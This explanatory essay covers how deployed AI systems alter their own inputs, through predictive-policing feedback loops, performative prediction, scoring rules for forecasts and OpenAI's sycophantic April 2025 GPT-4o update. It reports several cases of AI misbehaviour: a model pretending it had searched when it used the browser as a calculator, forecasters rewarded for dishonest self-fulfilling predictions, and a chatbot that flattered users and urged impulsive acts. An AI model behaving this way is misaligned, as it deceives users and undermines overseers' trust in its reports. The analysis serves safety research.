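# How interaction between an AI system and its environment makes alignment harder

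## What changes when an AI system is put to use

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers or users intend, or as a stated specification requires. A system's alignment is the degree to which it does so. Developers do most alignment work before release, by training and testing the system. After release, the system starts to affect its environment, which is everything outside the system that it affects or that affects it, such as users, data sources, other software, institutions and other AI systems. When a system's output alters its own later input, the result is called a feedback loop. A loop that starts only after release can expose the system to conditions that no earlier test included.

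### From training to release

Most current AI systems have a model at their core, a program that has learned from examples instead of following hand-written rules. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build these systems. They first gather and clean a very large body of text, images or other data. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, to reduce its mistakes on billions or trillions of examples. Post-training refines the result, often with a reward signal, a score used to make some outputs more likely and others less likely. The score can come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is right. The developers then combine the model with other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5,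 with a chat window, filters and access to the web. After release, the developers watch how people use the system, collect feedback and update it, so what users do can shape the next version.

Before release, developers test a model by giving it a set of inputs and scoring its outputs. The scores are useful only if they help predict how the model will behave later, on inputs nobody has written yet, and that prediction can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and real-world behaviour the "evaluation gap". They cite a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. This made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models.

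*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. The team, at OpenAI, took real conversations between users and an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted the misbehaviour in those replies, and the team used the count as its prediction. After release, the team checked the prediction by running the same grader on real traffic. When a kind of misbehaviour became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's older tests, which used deliberately difficult prompts. However, it was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. Its worst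 error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

The cause of that miss matters. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between their simulation software and the live product. With a perfect replica, they estimate, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in what people asked did less damage than one might have feared, which is a reason not to assume that every test fails on contact with users. But the method holds the past fixed. The new model writes one reply into an old conversation, and nobody answers it, so a user who gradually adapts to the new model never appears. (The team tried simulating several turns in early experiments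 and saw no meaningful gain.)

Holding past conditions fixed is even harder when the system edits files or sends network requests, because each action changes the environment for the next. Rebuilding all of that external state is often impractical, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The OpenAI team instead had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. With enough supporting material, such as a copy of the original code, the imitation was good enough that an AI judge could no longer tell it from the real thing.

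### Fixed inputs and closed loops

Engineers of self-driving cars describe this problem by distinguishing open-loop tests from closed-loop tests. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines an open-loop test as one in which the software faces fixed scenarios and its actions do not affect what comes next. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car carries out each decision and the simulated world responds, so the next input depends on what the car just did.

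Suppose the software steers slightly too far towards the kerb. In an open-loop test, the next camera image comes from a recording of a human driver who is still in the middle of the lane, and the error lowers the score by a fraction of a point. In a closed-loop test, the next image shows the kerb closer, and the software has to recover from a position that its training examples may rarely cover. Small errors can then compound into a crash. A recorded drive is one person's response to one sequence of events, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that even a slight deviation may make the recorded future infeasible.

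*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for driving programs that other researchers had tested in both open loop and closed loop. The traditional open-loop score measures how far the planned path lies from the human's path. Across seven programs, it had no statistically significant relation to closed-loop performance, and UniAD, the program with the smallest distance error, came second from last in closed-loop driving. A newer open-loop score checks for collisions, leaving the road and progress along the route. Its ranking of eight programs agreed closely with the closed-loop ranking (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement).

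So a fixed-input test can predict behaviour in a loop if it measures the right things, though eight programs is a small sample and there were exceptions. SafeDrive, the most cautious of the eight, ranked third on the newer open-loop score but fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its caution, which raised its open-loop score but led to penalties for slowness once the car had to complete a route.

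A car's steering changes what that one car sees next, while thousands of drivers may follow the same route advice at once. A navigation app detects that a bypass is clear and sends drivers there. The bypass fills up, the drivers' phones report slow traffic, and the app shows a jam that its own advice helped to create. Each recommendation may have been correct when the app made it. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) describes the general cycle, in which people's choices make up the data that train a recommender, the recommender influences their next choices, and those choices are used in the next round of training.

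Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated one half of this loop, the effect of navigation services on traffic, in Florence, Milan and Rome. They took routes from services such as Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom and raised the share of drivers who followed them from none to all, in steps of 10 percentage points. At full adoption, drivers used up to 14% fewer road segments, as traffic converged on the same main roads. In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions fell at low adoption, but past some threshold the benefit usually shrank. In Rome it sometimes reversed, and Bing Maps' routes eventually pushed emissions 9.1% above the level with no app. In Milan, however, Google Maps and TomTom still cut emissions by 19 to 22% when every driver followed their routes.

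Testing one route for one driver would have revealed none of this. Even TomTom's eco-routing, which takes fuel consumption into account for each trip, followed much the same pattern as the other services. The simulation left out any effect of the jams on the apps' later routes, because the researchers requested routes based on typical traffic.

### Shift that the system causes

When an AI system is put to use, the data it receives can differ from the data it was trained or tested on. This difference is called distribution shift, and most of it has nothing to do with the system. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a crash predictor that learned from summer data and is then used on snowy roads, where the snow would have fallen with or without the predictor. They contrast it with a program that warns drivers of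 imminent collisions. If the warnings work, drivers brake and avoid the crashes, so the program has changed the data. They call shift that the system itself causes auto-induced distributional shift.

Such a shift can be what everyone wants, as with the collision warnings. It becomes a problem when it lets the system score well without doing its intended job. A news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better. It can raise it just as well if its recommendations drive away the readers who are hard to predict, or change the interests of those who stay.

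A developer can easily miss that second way of improving. Krueger and colleagues built a tiny task in which a program guesses two random numbers. Each averages zero, so zero is the best guess for both, but guessing above 0.5 for one makes the other perfectly predictable on the next step. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not learn to exploit this. When the researchers trained several copies side by side and periodically replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, programs could learn to guess above 0.5, even though the measure of error had not changed. Moving the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that none benefited from the changes it caused, fixed the problem in the tiny tasks but did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

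An AI system can affect its own later inputs in three ways. First, its output can change events in the world, and records of those events come back as input. Route advice does this, as does any forecast that changes what it forecasts, which researchers call performative prediction. Second, the system can change the people who judge it. Users and raters supply reward signals, so a system whose answers change what those people like also changes the standard for its next round of training. Krueger and colleagues note that making human preferences easier to satisfy is one way to score better. Third, the system can affect its inputs through other agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps, such as running software or sending messages. When agents work together, one agent's output is another's input, and a tester who examined each agent alone has not seen those inputs. In all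 three cases the system is part of the world it acts on, which is why theorists call it an embedded agent.

### Two meanings of alignment

Researchers commonly treat alignment as a property of a model. The main training methods act on the model, so it seems natural to test the model afterwards and pronounce it aligned or not. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that what users actually meet is a model together with its setting. They write behaviour as

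$$B = f(M, S, C),$$

where $M$ is the model, $S$ is the software and instructions around it, and $C$ is the context: who uses it, for what, and under whose supervision. Their example is a medical assistant. One clinic passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. Another uses the same model but makes it ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The weights are identical and the behaviour is not, so no test of the weights alone can tell the two clinics apart.

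They also tested this with three models, four sets of surrounding instructions and 180 transcripts. One set included an instruction to help users check the model's answers. With that set, Claude Opus 4.7's score for this kind of help rose from 0.42 to 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 2, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. This is a small experiment on one property, but it suggests that we can't judge the model and its surroundings separately and add up the results.

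The obvious objection is practical. Tests of a model are cheap and repeatable, and they allow comparison between companies; every hospital and every office is different. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept the need for comparison and propose standard surroundings in which to test every model. That would help, but a feedback loop adds a difficulty that their formula leaves out, because the formula has no time in it. Write $B_t = f(M, S, C_t)$ for behaviour at time $t$, and let the context respond:

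$$C_{t+1} = g(C_t, B_t).$$

Even a perfect test of the model in its setting on release day measures only the first $B$. Forecasting each later $B$ requires knowing $g$, which describes how users, data and other systems react and is not a property of the model.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, gives a good reason not to define alignment so broadly that a system counts as aligned only if everything that follows from its use is good. If any bad outcome proves misalignment, then misalignment explains every failure and no test could count against that explanation. Großmann imagines an AI system that, in the year 2000, invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If transformers later did severe harm, the broad definition would make the inventor misaligned in hindsight, however faithfully it had followed its instructions. Alignment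 therefore has to be judged against intentions that people settled beforehand. By that standard, the navigation app may be perfectly aligned with each driver who asked for a fast route, even though the city still has a traffic jam. Großmann concludes that alignment in this sense is not enough for safety.

Others want the definition of alignment to include the setting. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers, found their definitions "diverse and often shallow", and proposed treating alignment as a continuing process between people and machines. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) offers a practical compromise for autonomous robots. Developers first reduce the failures that come from the system itself and document what they still do not know. Then a group of experts on the law, ethics and daily operation of the place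 where the robot will work lists what could go wrong there and decides what the robot should not do.

### Engineering and governance

That second job may fall entirely outside engineering. An engineering solution changes the model, its training, its tests or its technical surroundings. Governance of developers means the laws, duties, liability and outside scrutiny that apply to the companies building and releasing AI systems.

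The traffic jam has a possible engineering solution. *Three Pillars Towards Next-Generation Routing System* (2024) observes that current navigation systems predict traffic without accounting for the routes they recommend. It proposes converting planned routes into expected traffic, simulating where congestion will form, and sending some drivers another way. A company could build this without anyone's permission, but whether it would help the city is less certain. The company sees only its own users' routes, and a driver sent down a slower road for the common good can ignore the advice or switch to a rival's app.

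Bengio and colleagues describe the same kind of obstacle for AI in general. Many of the harms fall on people other than the company and its customers, and a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose ground to one that does not. Developers also hold information that outsiders lack. The OpenAI forecasts, for example, were most accurate with the company's private conversation logs. When the team used a public collection of chats instead, the average error grew from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. Rules can address some of these problems by requiring disclosure or assigning liability, but major laws take years to write, while the best systems improve from month to month.

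Großmann holds that technical work should complement political and institutional measures, not replace them. This leaves open how to divide the work between the two. For any given loop, one can ask whether the developer had the knowledge and tools to break it, and whether the developer had any reason to do so besides goodwill.

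## Predictive policing: forecasts that affect the data they learn from

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to forecast where crime is likely to happen next, and police departments use the forecasts to decide where to send patrols. The patrols produce some of the records the software learns from. Researchers understand this feedback loop unusually well, and have worked out in theory why it goes wrong and how a developer could stop it.

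PredPol, a company founded in 2012, sold the best-known American predictive policing software. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2021) describes how the software divides a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet and computes a risk of crime for each box and each shift, using only the time, place and type of recorded crimes. A box's risk has a constant part, and every recent crime adds a boost that fades with time, as the risk of aftershocks fades after an earthquake. In the city that Jabri studied, officers received the 24 riskiest boxes in each district and patrolled them between calls for service.

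A crime can enter police records because a resident reports it or because an officer discovers it on patrol. Officers can discover crimes only where they are, so a drug sale on a street without a patrol usually leaves no record. The software therefore forecasts recorded crime, which depends partly on where the police went. An article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, describes the result as "predicting future policing, not future crime".

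### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop as an urn of coloured balls, a standard device in probability theory. The model has one police officer and two districts, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each past record from A and a black ball for each past record from B. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and visits the district of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The mix of colours is the forecast, and it also sets the officer's chance of visiting each district.

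Suppose police find a crime on 6% of visits to A and 5% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues assume that each district should receive patrols in proportion to its crime, so A's fair share is 6/11, or about 55%, and B's is about 45%.

Let $x$ be the share of red balls. On a given day the officer adds a red ball with probability $0.06x$ and a black one with probability $0.05(1-x)$. The chance that the next new ball is red is therefore

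$$\frac{0.06x}{0.06x + 0.05(1-x)}.$$

With an even split, $x = 0.5$, this comes to 54.5%, which is exactly A's fair share, but the urn doesn't settle there. Once 54.5% of the balls are red, the officer visits A more often, and 59% of new balls are red. A's higher crime rate counts twice, because each visit to A finds more crime and A also gets more visits. The odds that the next ball added is red are always 1.2 times the current ratio of red balls to the others, so the red share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that it tends to 100% with probability one, however small the difference between the districts.

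That result describes the long run, and the drift towards it can be very slow. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, and we leave chance aside, A's share takes about 16,700 visits to reach two thirds, because each new ball matters less as the urn fills up. The drift is faster when old records are dropped. If a department trains each new forecast only on the latest large batch of records, A's share rises from 50% to 54.5%, 59% and 63.3% in the first three rounds, and reaches about 90% after twelve. PredPol also drops old records, since it is trained on a limited window of recent crime.

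Patrols can also become uneven when two districts have identical crime rates. If both rates are 5%, early luck determines the final split of patrols, and nothing later corrects it. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split between 0 and 100% is equally likely.

An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem. Suppose the developer compares each forecast with the next batch of records. When half of the patrols go to A, the forecast of A's share of the new records is off by 4.5 percentage points. When 90% go to A, the error is 1.5 points, and when all of them do, it is zero. The measured accuracy improves while the forecast moves away from the truth, because the patrols generate the test data as well as the training data.

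The fix is to give each discovery less weight the more often officers visit the district where it was made. If 80% of patrols go to A and 20% to B, 1,000 visits produce on average 48 discoveries in A and 10 in B. Dividing each number by the district's share of patrols gives 48/0.8 = 60 and 10/0.2 = 50, the true ratio of 6 to 5. Ensign and colleagues get the same ratio by randomly discarding each record from A with probability 80% and each record from B with probability 20%, which leaves 9.6 and 8 on average.

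| Share of patrols sent to A | A's share of new records, uncorrected | A's share of new records, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 54.5% | 59.0% | 54.5% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 95.8% | 54.5% |

Survey statisticians have used this kind of correction since 1952 for samples in which some people are more likely to appear than others. A department that knows where its patrols went could apply it by filtering its own records before giving them to a product it can't inspect. But the correction cannot supply missing data. If only 1% of patrols go to B, each discovery there gets a weight of 100, which makes the estimate unstable. If no patrols go there, the department has no discoveries from B to reweight.

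Ensign and colleagues also tested the repair with data from Oakland, California, which Kristian Lum and William Isaac had used in an earlier simulation of PredPol. The police had recorded 609 drug incidents in the busiest district and 7 in another district the researchers picked at random. Estimates from public health surveys suggested drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the busiest district. A fair split would have sent 61% of patrols there, but the uncorrected urn ended up sending all of them. The corrected urn settled near the fair split. The researchers then ran 300 one-year simulations of a version of PredPol's algorithm. Its forecasts varied widely from run to run. With filtered records, they were still noisy but centred on the right answer.

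Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because calls come from B whether or not an officer is there. Suppose the software gives equal weight to reported and discovered crime, and both follow the true rates of 6% in A and 5% in B. A's share then settles at about 56.8% instead of 100%, according to Ensign and colleagues' formula. That is only about two percentage points above the fair share, but the error grows when crime rates differ more.

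All of this depends on the generous assumption that officers discover crime at the rate at which it happens. Reweighting corrects for where officers go, but not for what they do there. If officers in A stop people for things that they would ignore in B, the corrected data will still reflect that difference. Ensign and colleagues accept that their repair might fail in such a case.

### Evidence from real police departments

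Whether the feedback loop occurs in practice depends on which crimes a department enters into the software and whether patrols raise or lower the recorded number of those crimes. Field studies have found both effects.

The Los Angeles police ran a randomised trial in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with twenty boxes to patrol, drawn by either an algorithm or a human analyst. The choice was random, and the officers did not know which had drawn the map. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts' boxes. But the algorithm's boxes also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher. In the Foothill division, they were 8.5% in the algorithm's boxes and 14.9% in the analysts' boxes. Total arrests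 in each division did not rise, and the shares of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not change detectably.

This is evidence against a runaway loop in one setting. The algorithm learned from burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report, and the extra arrests were not in its data. If it had learned from arrests, a doubling of arrests inside its own boxes would have been the kind of signal that drives the feedback in the urn model. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted for software that uses arrests or offences that police can choose to ignore. The trial also could not have detected a slow drift, because it switched between the two kinds of map from day to day, so any lasting effect of the patrols on the records carried over to both.

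On 20 November 2019, a large American city added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes used in its daytime PredPol forecasts, so officers began to receive different boxes. The software kept computing the old boxes without showing them to officers, which let Jabri compare boxes with patrols to boxes of similar risk without them. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes, and Jabri found no sign that the crime had moved to neighboring areas. Recorded traffic incidents seem to have increased, although this evidence is weaker.

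These effects push the next forecast in opposite directions. A burglary forecast is self-defeating if it brings a patrol that prevents the burglary. The records then show little crime in the box, the estimated risk falls, and the patrol may move on too soon. A forecast of traffic offences is self-fulfilling if officers go looking for offences, find them and record them. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on the types of crime in the data. Jabri also found a disproportionate effect on arrests of Black people in traffic incidents, where officers have the most discretion, so the harms may fall unequally.

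The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 agencies over nearly three years and concluded that the software perpetuated bias. PredPol called the data incomplete and erroneous but did not dispute that the reports were authentic. The predictions show where the software sent officers, but by themselves they are not enough to distinguish a feedback loop from bias that was already in the records when the software first learned from them.

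The benefits of the forecasts are also uncertain. In Los Angeles, at the average level of patrolling, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm was better. Several of the researchers who first reported those results in 2015 had a financial stake in PredPol, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a review from July 2026. Brantingham and Mohler both co-wrote the 2015 study. The review also reports that stricter tests gave more modest results, and that a randomised evaluation in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of programme evaluations, rates a similar experiment in Philadelphia "No Effects", although marked patrol cars there may have reduced property crime.

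The term "predictive policing" has lost favour more than the practice has. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) reports a workshop speaker's observation that the term had fallen out of favour while "data-driven policing" remained popular. In Britain, SPRITE+ Hub's *Policing and AI* lists forecasts of crime hotspots among the police uses of AI already under way. European Union law restricts some forms of crime prediction.

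Newer systems may track people instead of places. According to a September 2026 story by the news site 404 Media, relayed in Techdirt's *Predictive policing*, US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then pull drivers over. If later forecasts use the results of those stops, the urn's basic condition applies, because police find contraband only in the cars they search.

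### Predictions that change what they predict

This problem is not limited to policing. A bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make the borrower more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides a general mathematical framework for such cases.

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters, or weights. Textbook machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed probability distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, $D(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of the data that appear once model $\theta$ is in use. A loss function $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on a data point $z$. Repeated retraining then follows the rule

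$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

In words: put the current model $\theta_t$ to use, collect the data that result, and choose the model with the lowest average loss on those data. Retraining may reach a stable point, $\theta_{PS}$, where it changes nothing because the model is already the best fit to the data that its own use produces:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

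An optimal point, $\theta_{PO}$, has the lowest loss when we judge every model on the data that it would itself produce:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

The formulas differ only in what is inside $D$, but they can give different answers. Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$, a forecast of how many incidents the police will record in a district next week. Residents report 10 on average. A higher forecast brings more patrols, which discover an average of half an incident for each one forecast, so the outcome has mean $10 + 0.5\theta$. Suppose also that more patrols make the weekly count vary more, with variance $\theta$.

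With squared-error loss, $(y-\theta)^2$ for an outcome $y$, the best forecast for a fixed set of data is the mean outcome. Retraining therefore gives $\theta_{t+1} = 10 + 0.5\theta_t$. Starting from 0, the forecasts are 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on, halving the distance to 20 each time. When the forecast is 20, the average outcome is also 20, so retraining no longer changes the forecast.

But 20 isn't the best forecast. The average squared error is the variance plus the square of the gap between the mean and the forecast:

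$$\theta + (10 - 0.5\theta)^2.$$

At $\theta = 20$ the gap is zero and the loss is 20. At $\theta = 18$ the outcome averages 19, so the forecast is too low by one, and the loss is 18 + 1 = 19, the lowest possible. The slightly wrong forecast has a lower loss because it leads to fewer patrols and a less variable count. But retraining would move the forecast from 18 to 19, the average of the data at 18, then to 19.5, and eventually back to 20.

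Now suppose each incident in the forecast leads to 1.2 new ones, so that the mean is $10 + 1.2\theta$. The forecasts are then 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and so on, growing without limit. Although each retraining responds correctly to the latest data, it makes the next error larger.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

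Here $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data to the model, meaning that if the parameters move by some distance, the distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon$ times that distance. The distance between distributions is the "earth mover's distance", the least average distance one would have to carry probability to turn one distribution into the other. The constant $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and so how strongly the data favour the best model over nearby ones. The constant $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. If two copies of the procedure start from different models, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between their models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. When that factor is below one, the two copies converge to the same model.

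For squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so the condition becomes $\varepsilon < 1$. In the example only the mean affects retraining, so the slope of the mean plays the role of $\varepsilon$: with 0.5 the forecasts settle, and with 1.2 they run away. (The changing variance counts towards the formal $\varepsilon$ as well, but squared error ignores it when picking the best fit to fixed data.)

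If any part of the condition fails, Perdomo and colleagues can construct a case in which retraining never settles. They also give a simple example of a self-defeating forecast, in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise. Retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists. This is an extreme version of the deterrence that Jabri measured, in which patrols would prevent every predicted crime and crime would return whenever they left.

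When the data depend only weakly on the model, retraining does fairly well. Under somewhat different conditions on the loss, every stable point lies within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimal point, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss can change with the data. However, both kinds of point are defined by the loss on data that the model helped to create, and that loss can be low for a bad reason. In the urn, sending every patrol to A is a stable point because there are then no new records from B to contradict it.

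Low loss may not even be the goal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of American school districts that predict which students may fail to graduate so that they can help them. If the help works, those students graduate and the predictions turn out to be wrong.

### When the assumptions change

The original theory assumes that the world reacts fully before the next retraining. Traffic may settle within hours of new route advice, but borrowers can take years to learn what a lender's model rewards. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe later work by Brown and others in which the next data distribution depends on both the previous distribution and the model. Retraining still converges if the combined reaction is weak enough, but the possible distance between the stable model and the best model is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\varepsilon)$.

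Other researchers have studied several companies deploying models at once. Retraining can then reach a joint stable point under conditions much like the original ones, but Piliouras and Yu found that such systems can also behave chaotically. A company's retraining could therefore fail to settle because of its competitors, even if it would settle without them.

Modern neural networks violate another assumption, because their loss does not curve upwards from a single lowest point. For these networks, Li and Wai could show only that training approaches models that further small adjustments barely improve. Mofakhami and colleagues had more success by measuring changes in a model's outputs instead of its parameters. This is also more realistic, since drivers and borrowers react to the outputs and never see the parameters.

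Finding the optimal point is harder still, because it requires knowing how the data would change under models that nobody has used. One approach is to deploy several models, record the data that result from each, and fit a model of $D(\theta)$. *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (Bracale, Maity and colleagues, 2025) does this for settings in which a model affects the data only through people's choice among a few actions. For instance, an employer's hiring test may affect whether workers invest in a skill. By observing how many do so under different pass marks, the employer can estimate what the investment costs them and predict their response to a new pass mark.

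This remains mostly theory. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map from real deployments. Each deployment reveals the reaction to only one model, and trying many models could be slow, expensive or unethical. Most experiments therefore add an invented reaction to a real dataset. A police department or a bank can use the convergence condition to see what it would need to measure, but for most real systems nobody knows $\varepsilon$.

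### Forecasters who know that their forecasts matter

Retraining takes the latest data as given, but a forecaster who understands the reaction, whether a human expert or a capable AI system, can choose the forecast of 18 over the forecast of 20. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem. The paper is partly about "oracle AI", a proposed kind of system that makes forecasts but takes no other actions, which some researchers hope would be safer than an agent.

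A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the forecast and what then happens. It is "proper" if forecasters can expect the highest score by reporting their true beliefs. Take the quadratic rule for an event that may or may not happen. If the forecaster reports probability $p$ and the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

$$2\,[\,pq + (1-p)(1-q)\,] - p^2 - (1-p)^2.$$

If a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.58, while reporting 100% gives 0.40. No other report has a higher expected score than 70%. Reporting the believed probability is the best strategy here because the forecast doesn't affect the rain.

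Suppose instead that a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability $q$ now depends on the published forecast $p$. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, the two are equal when the published forecast is 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers call these forecasts fixed points and use them as their standard of honesty.

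Under the quadratic rule, the honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both score 0.82, while the honest forecast of 60% scores only 0.52, so the forecaster already has a reason to prefer a near-certain event to an uncertain one. But a forecast of 100% gets the highest score available, 0.89, even though it overstates the danger, because it causes enough withdrawals to raise the true probability of a bank run to 94.6%.

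The rule fails because the score now depends on both how closely the forecast matches the probability and how predictable the forecast makes the event. Near an honest forecast, a small distortion barely lowers the score through worse matching, but it can make the outcome noticeably more certain, so some distortion nearly always raises the score overall. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule (one under which only the honest report gets the top score when forecasts have no influence), some reactions make a dishonest forecast optimal. They also show that under fairly mild assumptions about a randomly chosen reaction, the best forecast is almost never honest unless it assigns some outcome a probability of exactly zero. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast differed from the true probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as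 the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers.

A better scoring rule helps only in part. When an event has two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, Oesterheld and colleagues can design rules that make the distortion as small as one likes. But under these rules, the incentive to be accurate varies enormously with the probability. An AI system trained with such a rule might learn to forecast probabilities near two thirds well and those near one half badly. The rule would still favour some honest forecasts over others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the distortion, and the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence.

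Removing the reward for influence restores the forecaster's honesty. To do this, the scorer holds the probabilities fixed at whatever the last forecast produced and finds the forecast that would have matched them best. Repeated retraining does this, so when it settles, it settles on an honest forecast. A prediction market, in which people bet on an event and the price serves as the forecast, comes close to an honest forecast if every trader is too small to move the price much. In the experiment by Krueger and colleagues, programs could learn to exploit their influence only when the researchers copied the best performers, because the copying rewarded programs for data that they had caused.

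Honesty does not determine which self-fulfilling forecast comes true. In the bank-run example, retraining from any forecast below 60% leads to 10%, and retraining from any forecast above 60% leads to 90%. Both results are accurate, and only the starting forecast determines whether the bank is likely to survive. Other researchers have proposed asking an oracle what would happen if nobody read its forecast. That removes the forecast's influence, but a depositor deciding whether to withdraw money today needs to know what will happen when everyone has read it.

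## The April 2025 ChatGPT update: training on users' reactions

Predictive policing software learns from records that its own forecasts helped to create, and a chatbot can similarly learn from users' reactions to its own answers. If people give better ratings to answers that please them, training on those ratings makes the chatbot more likely to give pleasing answers, even when they are wrong or bad for the user. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic.

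### The release and the rollback

Most of what outsiders know about the episode comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update to GPT-4o involved new post-training with several reward signals that reflect, for instance, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses how much weight each signal gets, and this weighting determines what the model learns when the signals conflict.

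The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This is plausible, but OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs data, so it is unknown how much that data contributed.

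The update generally did well on offline tests, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's required tests didn't cover sycophancy either, even though its Model Spec, the company's public statement of how its models should behave, discourages it. OpenAI launched the update because of the good test results, despite a few testers' unease.

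The A/B test was poorly suited to settle that question because it measured users' approval, which the new reward signal had also trained the model to win. A model that had learned to flatter users would do well on the test by flattering them.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage data and users' feedback that something was wrong. The new model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

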